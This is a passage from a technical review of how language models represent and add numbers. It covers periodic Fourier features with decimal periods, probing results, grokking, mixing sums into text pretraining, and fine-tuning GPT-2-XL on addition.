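for each frequency k, up to a common scale. Neighbouring months appear together most, which makes λ₁ large and puts the months on a circle. The circle persists even without the sentences in which two months appear together, because many other words also vary with the season. Something similar may explain why a model that never sees two numbers together still learns a good deal about last digits.

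The same reasoning, applied to numbers, suggests why embeddings learned from text tend to have decimal periods. If C(d) only fell with distance, the embeddings would form a smooth, rippled curve like the one that Karkada and colleagues derive for historical years, with no special role for 10. But if numbers that differ by 10, 20 or 30 also share more contexts than their distance alone would predict, C has a bump at every multiple of 10 and λ is large at the matching frequencies. In ordinary text, there is no comparable reason for numbers 7 or 113 apart to share extra contexts.

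Both the spikes and the probe's accuracy grew smoothly from the start of training, without the late jump seen in grokking. *Convergent Evolution* attributes the difference to the data, because a language model is constantly trained on new text and has no small, fixed set of examples to memorise first. The final quality also depends on the optimizer, the procedure that turns gradients into weight changes. All the runs in the table used Muon, which gave a κ of 85.4% on the original text. The more common AdamW gave 72.1%.

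These differences seem to affect later learning. When fine-tuned on ordinary 6-digit and 9-digit addition, the model trained on original text learned faster than the one trained on random draws. But the second model had also lost every link between numbers and their contexts, so separable remainders may be only part of the reason.

### Moduli other than 2, 5 and 10

The original 300-million-parameter model reached a κ of 96.1% for remainders modulo 2 and 63.5% modulo 5, but was near chance modulo 3, 7 and 9. A number's last digit determines its remainders modulo 2 and 5, while its remainders modulo 3, 7 and 9 depend on every digit.

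The κ of 34.9% modulo 4 may reflect only parity. A probe that detects only whether a number is odd or even can narrow four remainders down to two and guess correctly half the time, for a κ of 33%. Surprisingly, the score modulo 5 is lower than the score modulo 10, although the last digit determines both remainders. The geometry of a circle of period 10 could explain this. The digits 1 and 6, which have the same remainder modulo 5, are exactly opposite each other on that circle, so a linear probe can separate them easily but cannot put them in one class. Grouping them requires a circle of period 5 as well.

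Small transformers trained from scratch on another algorithmic task show the same bias towards the number base. Charton (2023), in *Learning the greatest common divisor*, trained four-layer models to find the greatest common divisor of two numbers written as digits in a chosen base. In base 10, the models learned the divisors 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16, the divisors 5 and 25, and products of the two groups. They ignored factors of 3, so they answered 5 when the correct answer was 15. In base 31, they learned only 1 and 31. In large bases, the models sometimes learned small primes that don't divide the base, but only very late in training. In one base-1000 run, the loss stayed flat for about 100 epochs, and then accuracy on pairs whose greatest common divisor is 3 rose from 0.2% to 93% within five epochs.

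Large language models also represent periods other than the decimal ones. *Convergent Evolution* probed eight pretrained models, and all of them separated remainders modulo 2, 5 and 10 almost perfectly. The results for other moduli varied widely.

| Model | Parameters | κ, modulo 3 | κ, modulo 7 | κ, modulo 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 124 million | Chance | Chance | Chance |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 1.3 billion | 34.3% | Chance | Chance |
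| Llama-3-8B | 8 billion | 99.8% | Chance | 10.5% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 671 billion | 98.8% | 84.4% | 92.0% |

The absence of 3 and 7 in the small models is therefore not a fixed limit of learning from text. The models differ in size, age and training data, so we can't tell from this comparison which of the three matters.

A model may also not use a remainder that its embeddings contain. Remainders modulo 3 and 4 together determine the remainder modulo 12, and the probe recovers both from Llama-3-8B, with κ of 99.8% and 82.0% respectively. Yet Feucht and colleagues found that Llama-3.1-8B, a close relative, adds months using features with periods 2, 5 and 10.

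### Exact values and an exception

*Pre-trained Language Models Learn Remarkably Accurate Representations of Numbers* (Kadlčík, Štefánik and colleagues, 2025) showed that a number's full value, not just its remainder, can be read accurately from a language model's input embeddings. Earlier probes had suggested that these representations were imprecise, but the fault lay in the probes. Because a model has only one input embedding for each number, a fair probe must be tested on numbers left out of its training. The paper's probe gives every candidate number a pattern of sines and cosines, learns a linear map from embeddings to these patterns, and picks the best match. It identified nearly every number from 0 to 999 in most of the Llama 3, Phi 4 and OLMo 2 models tested. Its accuracy was zero on random vectors and on shuffled embeddings, which indicates that the order it found came from the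 embeddings.

The waves seem to affect arithmetic. In the one-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, the probe misread only four numbers: 0, 4, 977 and 999. Kadlčík and colleagues adjusted these four embeddings to fit the pattern of the others, and the error rate on ordinary additions involving them fell from 17.6% to 13.0%. The experiment is small, but it changes only the embeddings. *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* (2025) also reports that a period-2 feature has a causal role in addition. This feature's spike in the Fourier spectrum appeared for one range of numbers but vanished when the range changed by a single number, which is another reason to test features by intervention.

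OLMo 2 32B is an exception. Its number embeddings show little regularity, and the wave-based probe does badly on them. Yet it made errors on only 0.05% of additions of numbers below 500 and 0.37% of subtractions of numbers below 1,000. OLMo 2 13B, which has regular waves, made errors on 0.21% and 0.17%, respectively. Good arithmetic therefore does not require clean waves in the input embeddings. Later layers might still construct them, since the probe tested only the input embeddings.

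A follow-up by much of the same team, *Language Models Learn Universal Representations of Numbers* (Štefánik, Mickus and colleagues, 2025), does not resolve this exception. The team left out models above 30 billion parameters for lack of hardware. They compared models from the same three families and found that the 63 strongest frequencies were the same in all of them. But they chose 63 because it was the largest number that gave perfect agreement, so the figure overstates how closely the models match. The shared frequencies may also partly reflect the fact that any given number appears about as often in one large body of text as in another. Their stronger evidence is that wave-based probes could decode numbers in ordinary sentences from most layers of six models, usually with over 90% accuracy.

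### Learning from sums alone

To test whether arithmetic leads to the same representations without text, *Convergent Evolution* trained the 300-million-parameter transformer from random weights on ordinary addition. Each run covered 3 billion tokens, with the loss computed only on the answer. The runs covered two versions of the task, each with both optimizers and two random seeds.

In the first version, the numbers had up to nine digits, and the tokenizer split them into groups of up to three. Every run developed sharp spikes, and probes recovered remainders modulo 2, 5 and 10 almost perfectly. Accuracy on unseen sums rose smoothly, without grokking.

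The second version used only sums up to 999, so each number and each answer was a single token. There are about 500,000 such sums, and each appeared around 1,000 times in training. This time the outcome depended on the optimizer and the seed. With Muon, spikes formed at frequencies unrelated to the decimal periods. With AdamW, one seed grokked after 1.5 to 2 billion tokens, while the other never generalised and did not fit all its training sums. The probes stayed near chance for every modulus.

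The difference follows from what the model has to predict. Suppose the task is 412,785 + 236,540 = 649,325, with each number split into two groups of three digits. The last group of the answer comes from 785 + 540 = 1,325, of which the model must output only 325 and carry the 1. In general, with groups counted from the right,

cᵢ = (aᵢ + bᵢ + γᵢ) mod 1000

where aᵢ and bᵢ are the groups of the two inputs, cᵢ is the group of the answer and γᵢ is the carry, either 0 or 1. The last group has no incoming carry, so predicting it is exactly modular addition with a modulus of 1000. A model trained on long ordinary sums thus has to learn a modular task that nobody set it.

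*Convergent Evolution* argues that, with tied embeddings, this raises the period-1000 power and therefore the power at every period that divides 1000. That step is weak because, for a list of 1,000 embeddings, the period-1000 power covers every frequency except zero, so it is positive for any embeddings that are not all identical. A better argument is that dropping the carry leaves some remainders unchanged. Dropping 1,000 from 1,325 leaves the last digit at 5, so a model can work out the last digit of the answer from the last digits of the inputs, which have only 100 combinations. Only periods that divide 1000 offer this kind of shortcut. The remainder modulo 7, for example, changes from 2 to 3.

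Single-token sums never wrap around, so they favour no period. As the paper points out, the training examples would be identical if the task were addition modulo 1000 or modulo 1111. The model can also succeed without any waves. In *Context Staircase*, Yao, Hang and Xu (2026) trained small feed-forward networks with one token per number and very small initial weights. In ordinary addition, larger inputs go with larger answers, and the embeddings quickly formed an ordered line, with an odd-even split appearing later. In a version of modular addition, every input occurs equally often with every answer, so a single number gives no information about the result. The embeddings at first pointed in nearly the same direction and the network learned nothing useful, but they later formed a ring. Modular addition with single tokens can therefore produce circles, as in the reference network, because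 the wrap-around is part of the task.

*Convergent Evolution* also separates the effect of tokenization from that of number length. Two models learned 6-digit addition, one with numbers split into groups of three digits and the other with most numbers as single tokens. Only the first developed the decimal spikes and separable remainders. The comparison is imperfect because the second tokenizer needs about a thousand times as many distinct number tokens, but the result agrees with the main runs.

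### Other number bases

If the periods come from splitting numbers into digits, changing the base should change the periods. *Convergent Evolution* tested this with 6-digit addition in bases 10, 15 and 16. Probes were again perfect modulo 2, 5 and 10 in base 10, and were perfect modulo 3, 5 and 15 in base 15. In base 16, the spikes fell at arbitrary frequencies and the probes stayed at chance.

The paper explains this pattern with the Chinese remainder theorem. Because 2 and 5 have no common factor, a remainder modulo 10 is equivalent to a pair of remainders, one modulo 2 and one modulo 5, and the model can do the addition separately for each. The same works for 15, using 3 and 5, but not for 16, which is 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 and so has no such pair of factors.

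This fits the three results but doesn't fully explain the failure in base 16. Parity is as much of a shortcut there as in base 10, because whether a sum is even still depends only on whether its two inputs are even, and dropping a carry of 16 doesn't change that. Charton's models also had no difficulty with bases that are powers of 2. In base 2, they learned all the powers of 2 up to 64 as common divisors. Both findings can hold, because Charton's task, unlike addition, directly rewards knowledge of divisibility. Still, the base-16 run shows that a wrap-around in the task doesn't guarantee orderly circles.

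### Consequences for a prime modulus

Training on text and training on long decimal sums both favour number representations with periods of 2, 5 and 10. None of these periods divides 113, or any other prime above 5, so neither kind of training produces the circular representations that the clock algorithm needs for addition modulo such a prime.

This shouldn't prevent a pretrained model from learning the clock. The embeddings have far more than 113 dimensions, so as long as the 113 number vectors are linearly independent, an early layer can learn a linear map that sends them to any circle. The same is true of random vectors, so decimal structure gives the model no obvious advantage in learning the clock. It does help with the ordinary sum in sum-then-reduce. But the model still has to learn the reduction, where it must detect when the sum has reached 113 and then subtract 113, which changes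 the last digit too.

Fine-tuning might also adjust the period of a circle that the model already has. The frequency k = 11 has the period closest to 10, at 113/11, or about 10.27. If models fine-tuned on this task used k = 11 much more often than networks trained from scratch, that would suggest they had adapted circles learned from text. Another test is to compare addition mod 100 with addition mod 101. The two addition tables are almost the same size, but the decimal periods divide 100 and not 101. The advantage of 100 over 101 should therefore be larger for a pretrained model that relies on those periods than for a network trained from scratch.

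## Algorithmic examples mixed into text training

*Convergent Evolution* trained some models on text and others on sums. In a run that mixes the two, both sums and text such as prices and dates update the embedding of 57. Mixing therefore tests whether a model that could learn the toy circuit still learns it while learning language.

### Shares, repeats and number tokens

If m is the share of algorithmic tokens in a stream of N tokens, the stream contains m·N tokens of sums and (1 − m)·N tokens of text. There are two ways to raise m, and Petty, van Steenkiste and Linzen (2024), in *How Does Code Pretraining Affect Language Model Task Performance?*, name them for mixtures of text and program code. In a *competitive* design N stays fixed, so every token of code replaces a token of text. In an *additive* design the amount of text stays fixed, and the stream grows to

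N = N_text / (1 − m)

A model trained on a competitive mixture may differ only because it saw less text, and one trained on an additive mixture may differ only because it trained for longer. To control for the longer training, Petty and colleagues also trained baselines on text alone, using the same total number of tokens as each additive mixture.

The models were transformers with about 374 million parameters, trained on 132 billion tokens in the competitive design and up to 264 billion in the additive one, with five random seeds per mixture. On multiple-choice questions in ordinary multi-digit arithmetic, accuracy in the competitive runs rose until code made up 40% to 50% of the training data, then tended to fall. The fall could be due to the text that code displaced. Accuracy rose modestly in the additive runs, which kept all their text, but those runs stopped at 50% code, about where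 the fall begins, so comparing the two designs can't show whether lost text caused it. On a task that turns active English sentences into passive ones, accuracy declined with more code in both designs, so loss of text can't be the whole explanation for that decline.

Code is not an algorithmic task in the sense used here, and Petty and colleagues measured answers, not circuits. Their designs carry over to sums, but sums bring a complication of their own, which is repetition. If an example such as "57 + 88 = 32" takes six tokens including the line break, the reference network's 3,830 training pairs fill only 22,980 tokens, and each pair appears m·N / 22,980 times. For a stream of 10 billion tokens, the length of the text runs in *Convergent Evolution*, this gives:

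| Share of sums | Tokens of sums | Appearances of each pair |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 1 million | 44 |
| 0.1% | 10 million | 435 |
| 1% | 100 million | 4,350 |
| 10% | 1 billion | 43,500 |

The sums would have to make up about 2.3% of the training tokens to match the reference network's 10,000 passes before generalisation, and about 9.2% to match all 40,000. The training would still not be equivalent, because weight decay is applied once per step, however many sums the batch contains. With batches of half a million tokens, 10 billion tokens give 20,000 steps at any value of m.

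The sums can use the same number tokens as the text or 113 symbols of their own. If they share tokens, the decimal periods the model learns from text can affect how it adds. Separate symbols start out with no numerical meaning, as in the small network, so the text can affect addition only through the shared layers. When the same pair of numbers appears twice in one training sequence, the model can copy the earlier answer instead of computing it.

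### Sums among Shakespeare's dialogue

The early experiment in *Teaching Arithmetic to Small Transformers* inserted addition examples between chunks of dialogue from Shakespeare's plays. Each character was a token, and the plays contributed 1,115,394 tokens. A set of 10,000 plain additions of up to three digits, such as "128+367=495", contributed 120,027 tokens. Another 3,000 examples, with a detailed scratchpad that writes out every digit sum and carry before the answer, contributed 813,510. In the full mixture, Shakespeare made up 54% of the tokens, the scratchpad examples 40% and the plain additions 6%. The runs varied the number of examples in one format while keeping the other fixed.

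Accuracy on unseen additions rose as the training data included more additions. NanoGPT, with 10.6 million parameters, did plain addition almost perfectly after training on 40,000 plain examples (about 20% of the tokens), as long as the prompt began with solved examples. One solved example produced most of the gain, and a second or third added little. A GPT-2 model with 85 million parameters did better in both formats.

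The solved examples seem to help through their format, which makes it clear that a sum comes next, rather than by teaching the model to add. In the paper's test of a NanoGPT model trained on plain addition alone, with letters in its vocabulary but no text in its data, examples with wrong answers helped nearly as much as correct ones. Accuracy without a prompt can therefore understate what a mixed model can compute, and a rise in accuracy with m may partly reflect better recognition of sums. A similar effect appeared when one model learned addition, subtraction, multiplication, sines and square roots together, without text. Its accuracy on addition was 88.0% with no examples, 96.5% after solved additions and 96.9% after solved subtractions.

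That joint run also shows that tasks in one stream can help or hurt each other. Without a prompt, the jointly trained model was more accurate than models trained on a single operation at multiplication (14.3% vs. 4.6%) and addition (88.0% vs. 84.1%), but less accurate at subtraction (72.8% vs. 80.0%).

Placing text before the sum generally lowered accuracy, and long passages lowered it most. The exception was NanoGPT on plain addition, which stayed accurate after text once the training data contained enough sums. Many sums in the mixed data directly follow dialogue, so the model was trained on switching from text to addition. Text prompts did lower the accuracy of the NanoGPT trained on addition alone, whose data contained no such switches.

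The introduction to *Teaching Arithmetic to Small Transformers* lists perplexity, a measure of how poorly a model predicts text, as a second quantity of interest. But the plots for the mixed runs show only accuracy on addition, so they do not show how much worse the model became at predicting Shakespeare as it learned arithmetic. The experiment measured only behaviour, not circuits. The plays could have taught the model little, if anything, about the structure of numbers, because they contain almost no digits and the model saw digits almost entirely in the sums. A model trained on web pages also sees digits in ordinary text.

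### Arithmetic and grammar circuits after ordinary pretraining

Web text contains sums, so every large language model has had some mixed training, though nobody controlled the mixture for this purpose. In *Are Linguistic and Arithmetic Circuits Dissociated in LLMs?*, Kisako, Kuribayashi and Sasano (2026) compared the circuits that five open models use for arithmetic and for language. The models have 1.7 to 8 billion parameters and come from the Qwen3, Llama and Gemma families.

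The ten tasks include several controls. One task is arithmetic with three terms, such as 2 * 1 + 3, and another presents the same expressions in words. If the vocabulary determined the circuit, the circuits for these two tasks should differ. A third task asks the model to spell out the expression in words without calculating it, so it has the same input as the first task but needs a different ability. The language tasks include verb agreement ("The keys on the cabinet" should continue with "are") and the choice between "he" and "she".

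For each task, Kisako and colleagues scored connections with EAP-IG on 500 pairs of inputs and kept the top 2.5%. They then ran each circuit on the other tasks, with all remaining connections carrying activity from the corrupted input. The table gives some of the faithfulness scores for Qwen3-8B, where 1 matches the full model and 0 the corrupted run:

| Circuit taken from | Arithmetic in digits | Arithmetic in words | Spelling out | Verb agreement | "He" or "she" |
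|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic in digits | 0.60 | 0.53 | 0.40 | −0.01 | 0.01 |
| Arithmetic in words | 0.61 | 0.57 | 0.57 | −0.01 | 0.03 |
| Spelling out | 0.48 | 0.42 | 0.98 | 0.10 | 0.03 |
| Verb agreement | 0.24 | 0.23 | 0.06 | 1.13 | 0.48 |
| "He" or "she" | 0.23 | 0.25 | 0.11 | 0.22 | 1.01 |

The two arithmetic circuits are nearly interchangeable, but neither is useful for grammar. Overlap between the circuits' connections, measured by the Jaccard index, was generally low, but it was comparatively high between the two arithmetic formats and between spelling out an expression and converting it back. Kisako and colleagues conclude that arithmetic and language rely on largely separate circuits.

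The evidence is weaker in the other direction. The grammar circuits reach 0.23 and 0.24 on arithmetic in digits, around 40% of what the arithmetic circuit achieves. Comparing them with a random set of connections of the same size would show how much of this is specific to grammar. The circuit for spelling out reaches 0.48, although that task involves no calculation. Kisako and colleagues suspect that keeping a fixed 2.5% of connections includes some that the easier task doesn't need. When they instead kept the smallest circuit with a faithfulness above 0.85 on its own task, the transfer to arithmetic shrank.

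Another task was to identify which operation comes first in an expression such as 6 + 2 * 5. Its circuit scored 0.24 on arithmetic in Qwen3-8B, no better than the circuit for verb agreement. A person would need to work out the order of operations before calculating, but this result suggests that the model may not work in these steps. Similarly, a circuit for modular sums need not follow the textbook procedure.

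By contrast, Li and Subramani found that removing one task's circuit damaged other tasks almost as much as its own. The two results could both hold, because Li and Subramani's circuits were sets of attention heads and whole MLP blocks, while those of Kisako and colleagues are sets of connections. Arithmetic and grammar can run through the same MLP blocks along different connections. No two of the five models differ only in the amount of arithmetic in their training data, so it is unclear whether the separation is a general outcome of joint training or depends on how many sums the model was trained on and when.

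### The late jump in OLMo 2

More direct evidence on timing comes from the one-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model, whose developers released checkpoints from throughout training. Li and Subramani examined eight checkpoints from the main phase, which covered about 4 trillion tokens, and two from late phases of about 51 billion tokens each. In a late phase, the model trains on curated data while the learning rate, which sets the size of each weight update, falls. Accuracy on ordinary addition rose from 2% to 37% after a late phase about 1% as long as the main one.

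Li and Subramani think the curated data is the likely cause, since such mixtures emphasise material that resembles test tasks. The falling learning rate is another possible explanation, because it often improves a model by itself. Training on the main phase's data with the same schedule would separate the two effects.

Their circuit measurements don't show what changed inside the model. For each task, they measured the share of an example's circuit made up of components that recur in at least 95% of examples. This share was highest in the first 32 billion tokens, at 44% to 67% depending on the task. For addition, it fell to between 7% and 19% for the rest of the main phase. The circuits were most uniform while the model could hardly add, so uniformity alone is a poor indicator of whether an addition circuit exists.

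Ablation also did not show whether the late phase built a new circuit or strengthened one that was already there but too weak to determine the answer. When a model gets only 2% of additions right, ablation can barely lower its accuracy. This model also has only 272 attention heads and MLP blocks, so removing even a few at random does substantial harm. Probing the earlier checkpoints for the sum would be one way to find out.

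### Grokking in a stream of mostly new data

The addition runs in *Convergent Evolution* suggest that a gap between fitted and unseen examples can open only if examples repeat. In a mixed stream, the text is mostly new, but a small table of sums recurs. The model could therefore grok the sums while its loss on text declines smoothly, and a loss averaged over the whole stream would barely show the grokking.

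In *A Pre-Training Analogue of Grokking in Language Models*, Muckatira, Shivagunde and colleagues (2026) looked for a similar delay in what models learn from text. They trained models with 35, 60 and 130 million parameters for 2,000 steps on about 200 million tokens of web text. Every 100 steps, they tested each model on pairs of sentences such as "Paula references Robert" and "Paula reference Robert". A model passed a pair if it gave the grammatical sentence the higher probability.

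To imitate a train/test split, they took the short phrases that contain the contrast from each pair, here "Paula references" and "Paula reference". They counted a pair as exposed if either phrase appeared word for word in the training text. Accuracy reached 80% on the exposed pairs first. In the 60-million-parameter models, it reached 80% on the unexposed pairs 100 to 900 steps later for five grammatical constructions.

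Muckatira and colleagues compared these lags with those from 1,000 random splits of the same sizes. For each of the five constructions, the lag was significantly longer than those from the random splits in at least two runs. A sixth construction showed no lag. The researchers had started with 67 constructions and excluded all but these six, including those that the models learned almost at once or never learned, so the result doesn't show how common such delays are.

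Another, simpler explanation for the lag is that phrases that occur in a corpus tend to consist of common words, and a model may judge sentences with common words correctly sooner, whether or not it has seen the exact phrase. Random splits control for the number of pairs but not for how common the words are. A phrase also counts as exposed if it occurs anywhere in the 2,000 steps, even if it first occurs after the model has learned the construction. The experiment shows that abilities can emerge at different times while the training loss falls smoothly, but it is much weaker evidence that the models first memorised phrases and then found a rule.

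Muckatira and colleagues point out that Li, Fan and Zhou, in their earlier study of OLMoE, fine-tuned the checkpoints before testing them, so the delay might not come from pretraining alone.

A mixed stream with modular sums would show the model a small set of examples thousands of times, which neither study did. Whether the model groks the sums probably depends on m. At 0.01%, each pair appears 44 times over the whole run, so the updates from text may overwrite a memorised sum before the model sees it again. At 10%, each pair appears about as many times as it did for the reference network. In between, it's hard to predict whether text would speed up generalisation by making memorised answers harder to maintain, or prevent it by taking up the weights that a general method needs.

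### The missing experiment

No published study appears to have mixed modular addition examples into natural text and then reverse-engineered the trained model. The text runs in *Convergent Evolution* would be a good basis for one, because their tokenizer encodes each number below 113 as a single token. The paper already includes many training runs of its 300-million-parameter transformer, so a few dozen more should be feasible.

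The sums would use a modulus of 113, to allow comparison with the reference network, and would make up 0.1%, 1% or 10% of the training data. As with that network, the model would train on 30% of the pairs. The held-out pairs would include a solid square of the addition table, as in *Case-Based or Rule-Based*. Runs would be competitive by default, with sums replacing text, because even a 10% share removes only a tenth of the text. An additive run at that share, which keeps all the text, could show whether the loss matters.

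A 300-million-parameter model trained on such a mix may have no ordinary addition to reuse. The OLMo 2 model is about three times as large and had seen hundreds of times as much data, yet it got 2% of ordinary additions right before its late phase. If the smaller model learned the clock, the reason might only be that sum-then-reduce was never available. Half of the runs should therefore replace some of the text with ordinary sums, keeping the number of modular sums unchanged. If the models in these runs used sum-then-reduce instead of the clock, that would be strong evidence that a model reuses existing circuits when it has them.

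Several comparison runs would be necessary to attribute a difference to language:

| Comparison run | What it tests |
|---|---|
| The same sums without text, over the same number of steps | Whether a second kind of data changes the circuit at all |
| Sums mixed with text whose tokens are in random order | Whether the structure of language matters, beyond competition for weights |
| Sums mixed with text whose numbers are random draws | Whether the contexts of numbers matter |
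| Sums written in 113 private symbols, mixed with normal text | Whether the effect comes through the number embeddings |
| Text without modular sums | What the sums cost in text prediction, and whether the circuit tests give false positives |
| Sums with fixed but random answers, mixed with normal text | How easily the model memorises a table that has no rule |

The run without text needs the same number of steps as the mixed run, because weight decay would otherwise act fewer times. Researchers can match the steps by keeping the mixed run's batches and deleting the text from them. Every condition also needs several seeds.

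The possible outcomes predict different results:

| Outcome | Pairs in the missing square | Sums of 113 or more | Swapping in a units digit of 5 for 70 + 60 | Ablating the modular circuit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toy circuit | As accurate as without text | Learned together with smaller sums | Answer stays 17 | Ordinary addition survives |
| Sum-then-reduce | Accurate if ordinary addition is | Learned later than smaller sums | Answer becomes 22 | Ordinary addition fails too |
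| Hybrid | As accurate as without text | Learned together with smaller sums | Answer stays 17 | Ordinary addition fails only if the ablation includes the shared early parts |
| Memorisation | Mostly wrong | No systematic difference | Answer stays 17 | Ordinary addition survives |

The predictions in the second column can be tested without access to the model's internals. The clock method handles 70 + 60 as easily as 20 + 30, but sum-then-reduce needs an extra step for 70 + 60 because it must subtract 113 from the ordinary sum. A model that uses sum-then-reduce should therefore get sums below 113 right first, and while it is still learning it should sometimes answer 130 instead of 17. The training set would have to contain equal numbers of both kinds of sum, because otherwise the model might do better on the smaller sums only from having had more practice on them.

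Researchers need to compare the first column with the run without text, not with a fixed pass mark, because even a from-scratch network that has grokked may fail in the square. If it does, they cannot use the square to tell the toy circuit from memorisation and would have to examine the output scores instead. These should follow the cosine formula in a model with the toy circuit, but not in one that memorised its pairs.

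An unchanged answer after the swap is also ambiguous, because the swap may have targeted the wrong part of the network. In the runs with ordinary sums, researchers can first find a place where swapping the units digit changes the answer to an ordinary sum, then make the same swap there on modular sums. If the modular answer doesn't change, the model represents the units digit but doesn't use it for the modular task.

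The results with Shakespeare suggest testing every checkpoint with and without solved examples in the prompt. If adding text to the training data lowers accuracy only when the prompt has no examples, the model is probably failing to recognise the task, and the circuit itself may be intact. The circuit tests should then use the prompt with examples, because otherwise they will mostly measure how the model distinguishes sums from ordinary text.

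## Fine-tuning a pretrained model on addition

A model trained on a mix of text and sums learns about numbers from both at once. Fine-tuning separates the two sources by training on the sums only after pretraining. Researchers can then measure what the text contributed by comparing the fine-tuned model with a copy of the network trained on the same sums from random weights. *Pre-trained Large Language Models Use Fourier Features to Compute Addition* (Zhou, Fu and colleagues, 2024) makes the closest comparison of this kind. The task was ordinary addition, but the fine-tuned model used some modular addition to compute the sum.

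### A rough size and a last digit

Zhou and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2-XL, which has 48 layers and about 1.5 billion parameters. Its tokenizer has a single token for every number up to 520, so they limited the two inputs to 260 each. They put each pair into one of five phrasings, such as "Put together 15 and 93", and trained on 80% of the examples, about 27,400. After 50 epochs the model got 99.74% of the held-out sums right.

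The training set contained 80% of the pairs, so almost every held-out sum had close neighbours in it, and the model could have pieced its answers together from similar sums. The model's internal activations provide better evidence. Zhou and colleagues used the logit lens, which applies the unembedding matrix to the residual stream after each layer as if that layer were the last. The answers decoded between layers 20 and 30 were mostly wrong but often within 10 of the correct one.

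They then applied the same matrix separately to the output of each MLP and attention module, which gives a score from each component for every number from 0 to 520. For 15 + 93 = 108, most MLPs gave higher scores to numbers close to 108. Nearly all attention modules, and some MLPs, gave higher scores to numbers that have the same remainder as 108 when divided by a number such as 2, 5 or 10. For example, the MLP in layer 33 gave higher scores to even numbers, and the attention module in layer 40 gave higher scores to numbers with the same remainders as 108 modulo 5 and 10.

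In the Fourier spectrum of these scores, the short waves that stood out had periods of about 2, 2.5, 5 and 10. (On whole numbers, a wave of period 2.5 repeats every 5 steps, so it also depends only on the remainder modulo 5.) The MLPs had strong long waves as well. In idealised form, the score of a candidate answer c is

score(c) = Σ_T w_T cos(2π(c − a − b)/T)

where T runs over the periods and w_T is the weight of each wave. The table gives the value of four of these waves for 15 + 93, before weighting.

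| Candidate | Period 2 | Period 5 | Period 10 | Sum of these three | Period 520 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 108 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| 107 | −1 | 0.31 | 0.81 | 0.12 | 0.9999 |
| 98 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 0.993 |
| 8 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 0.35 |

The short waves easily separate 108 from 107, but only the long waves can separate it from numbers with the same last digit, such as 98 and 8. The long waves don't have to be precise, because a long wave still ranks 108 above 98 and 118 if its peak is anywhere between 103 and 113. Zhou and colleagues found that the model places the peak of its longest wave inaccurately. That wave is also nearly flat around its peak, so it needs a large weight or a contribution from waves of intermediate length. A wave of period 52 that peaks at 108, for example, would have a value of only 0.35 at 98.

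This procedure needs no carrying. The last digit comes from 5 + 3, the approximate size comes from the full numbers, and together they leave only one possible answer. The formula has the same form as the clock algorithm's, and the short waves amount to addition modulo 2, 5 and 10. But these periods come from decimal notation, whereas the clock's periods depend on the modulus of the task.

The analysis covers the waves in the scores but not how the model computes them from 15 and 93. *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* proposes that three other pretrained models use a version of the clock algorithm for this computation.

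### Filtering out the waves

To test whether the model depends on these waves, Zhou and colleagues filtered them out of the components' outputs. For an output vector h and a set of frequencies, the filter finds the closest vector h̃ whose scores contain none of those frequencies:

minimise ‖h̃ − h‖² subject to F(ν) · h̃ = 0 for every frequency ν in the set

Here F(ν) is the Fourier component of the unembedding vectors of the numbers. The researchers set the boundary between low and high frequencies at a period of 10.4, so the wave of period 10 barely counts as high. The table shows accuracy on the test sums after filtering every layer. Without filtering, accuracy was 99.74%.

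| Filtered components | Without low frequencies | Without high frequencies |
|---|---|---|
| MLPs | 35.89% | 98.10% |
| Attention modules | 99.12% | 78.36% |
| Both | 5.94% | 27.08% |

The errors match the proposed roles. Without low frequencies in the MLPs, the wrong answers were off by multiples of 10, such as 10, 50 or 100, so the last digit was still right. Without high frequencies in the attention modules, every error was smaller than 6, so the answers were roughly the right size but the exact digit was wrong. If the model were looking up memorised answers, its errors would not be expected to follow these two patterns.

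In another test, the filter kept only one wave in every component. When that wave had period 2, the model's answer had the right parity 99.59% of the time. When it had period 520, more than 96% of the answers were wrong, but they clustered around the correct one.

Zhou and colleagues conclude that MLPs mainly estimate the size and attention modules mainly determine the remainder. The bottom row of the table suggests that these roles overlap more than their conclusion implies. Filtering out high frequencies lowers accuracy by 1.6 percentage points in the MLPs and 21.4 in the attention modules, but by 72.7 in both at once. The MLPs must therefore contain a good deal of information about the remainder, which the model can use when attention doesn't supply it. The low frequencies in attention are a similar backup, since removing them has little effect unless those in the MLPs are removed too.

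The experiment had no control that removed an equal number of random directions. The high-frequency filter deletes at least four times as many directions as the low-frequency one, which could account for some of the damage to attention. This difference makes the MLP result more convincing, though, because the larger deletion harmed the MLPs less than the smaller one did.

### The same network from random weights

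For comparison, Zhou and colleagues trained GPT-2-XL from random weights on the same sums, and it reached 94.44% accuracy. Neither its number embeddings nor the scores from its layers had spikes at short periods. All its wrong answers were within 2 of the right one, as one would expect if the model estimated the size of the sum without separate information about the last digit. They conclude that pretraining is "crucial for this mechanism".

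The from-scratch network trained for 500 epochs, against 50 for the fine-tuned one, and its learning rate started ten times as high. With batches of 16, it made about 856,000 updates on the sums, against 86,000 for the fine-tuned network. It may still have stopped too early. Its learning rate fell steadily to zero, which makes accuracy level off at the end of a run whether or not the network could have improved further. Single-token addition can also generalise very late. The one AdamW run in *Convergent Evolution* that did so needed at least 250 million examples, while the from-scratch GPT-2-XL saw fewer than 14 million.

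The task itself is a bigger problem for the conclusion. In *Convergent Evolution*, which all four researchers later co-wrote, single-token sums led to different features depending on the seed and the optimizer. The missing spikes in GPT-2-XL could therefore be due to the number format, the seed or the optimizer. Long sums also produce decimal features, so pretraining on text isn't the only way to get them.

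The missing waves may not fully explain the lower accuracy. GPT-2-small, with 124 million parameters, also had no spikes when trained from random weights on the same sums, but it reached only 53.95%. That is 40 points below the from-scratch GPT-2-XL, which was only 5 points below the fine-tuned GPT-2-XL. The two from-scratch runs differed in model size, learning rate and number of epochs, so any of these could be responsible for the 40-point gap. And in the *Convergent Evolution* run that did generalise, a linear probe could not read the last digit from the embeddings.

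In principle, a precise estimate of the sum's size is enough for ordinary addition. Information about the last digit makes the task easier because the estimate then only has to be within 5 of the answer, not within one half. The experiment is therefore better evidence about what is easy to learn than about what is necessary.

### Transplanting the embeddings

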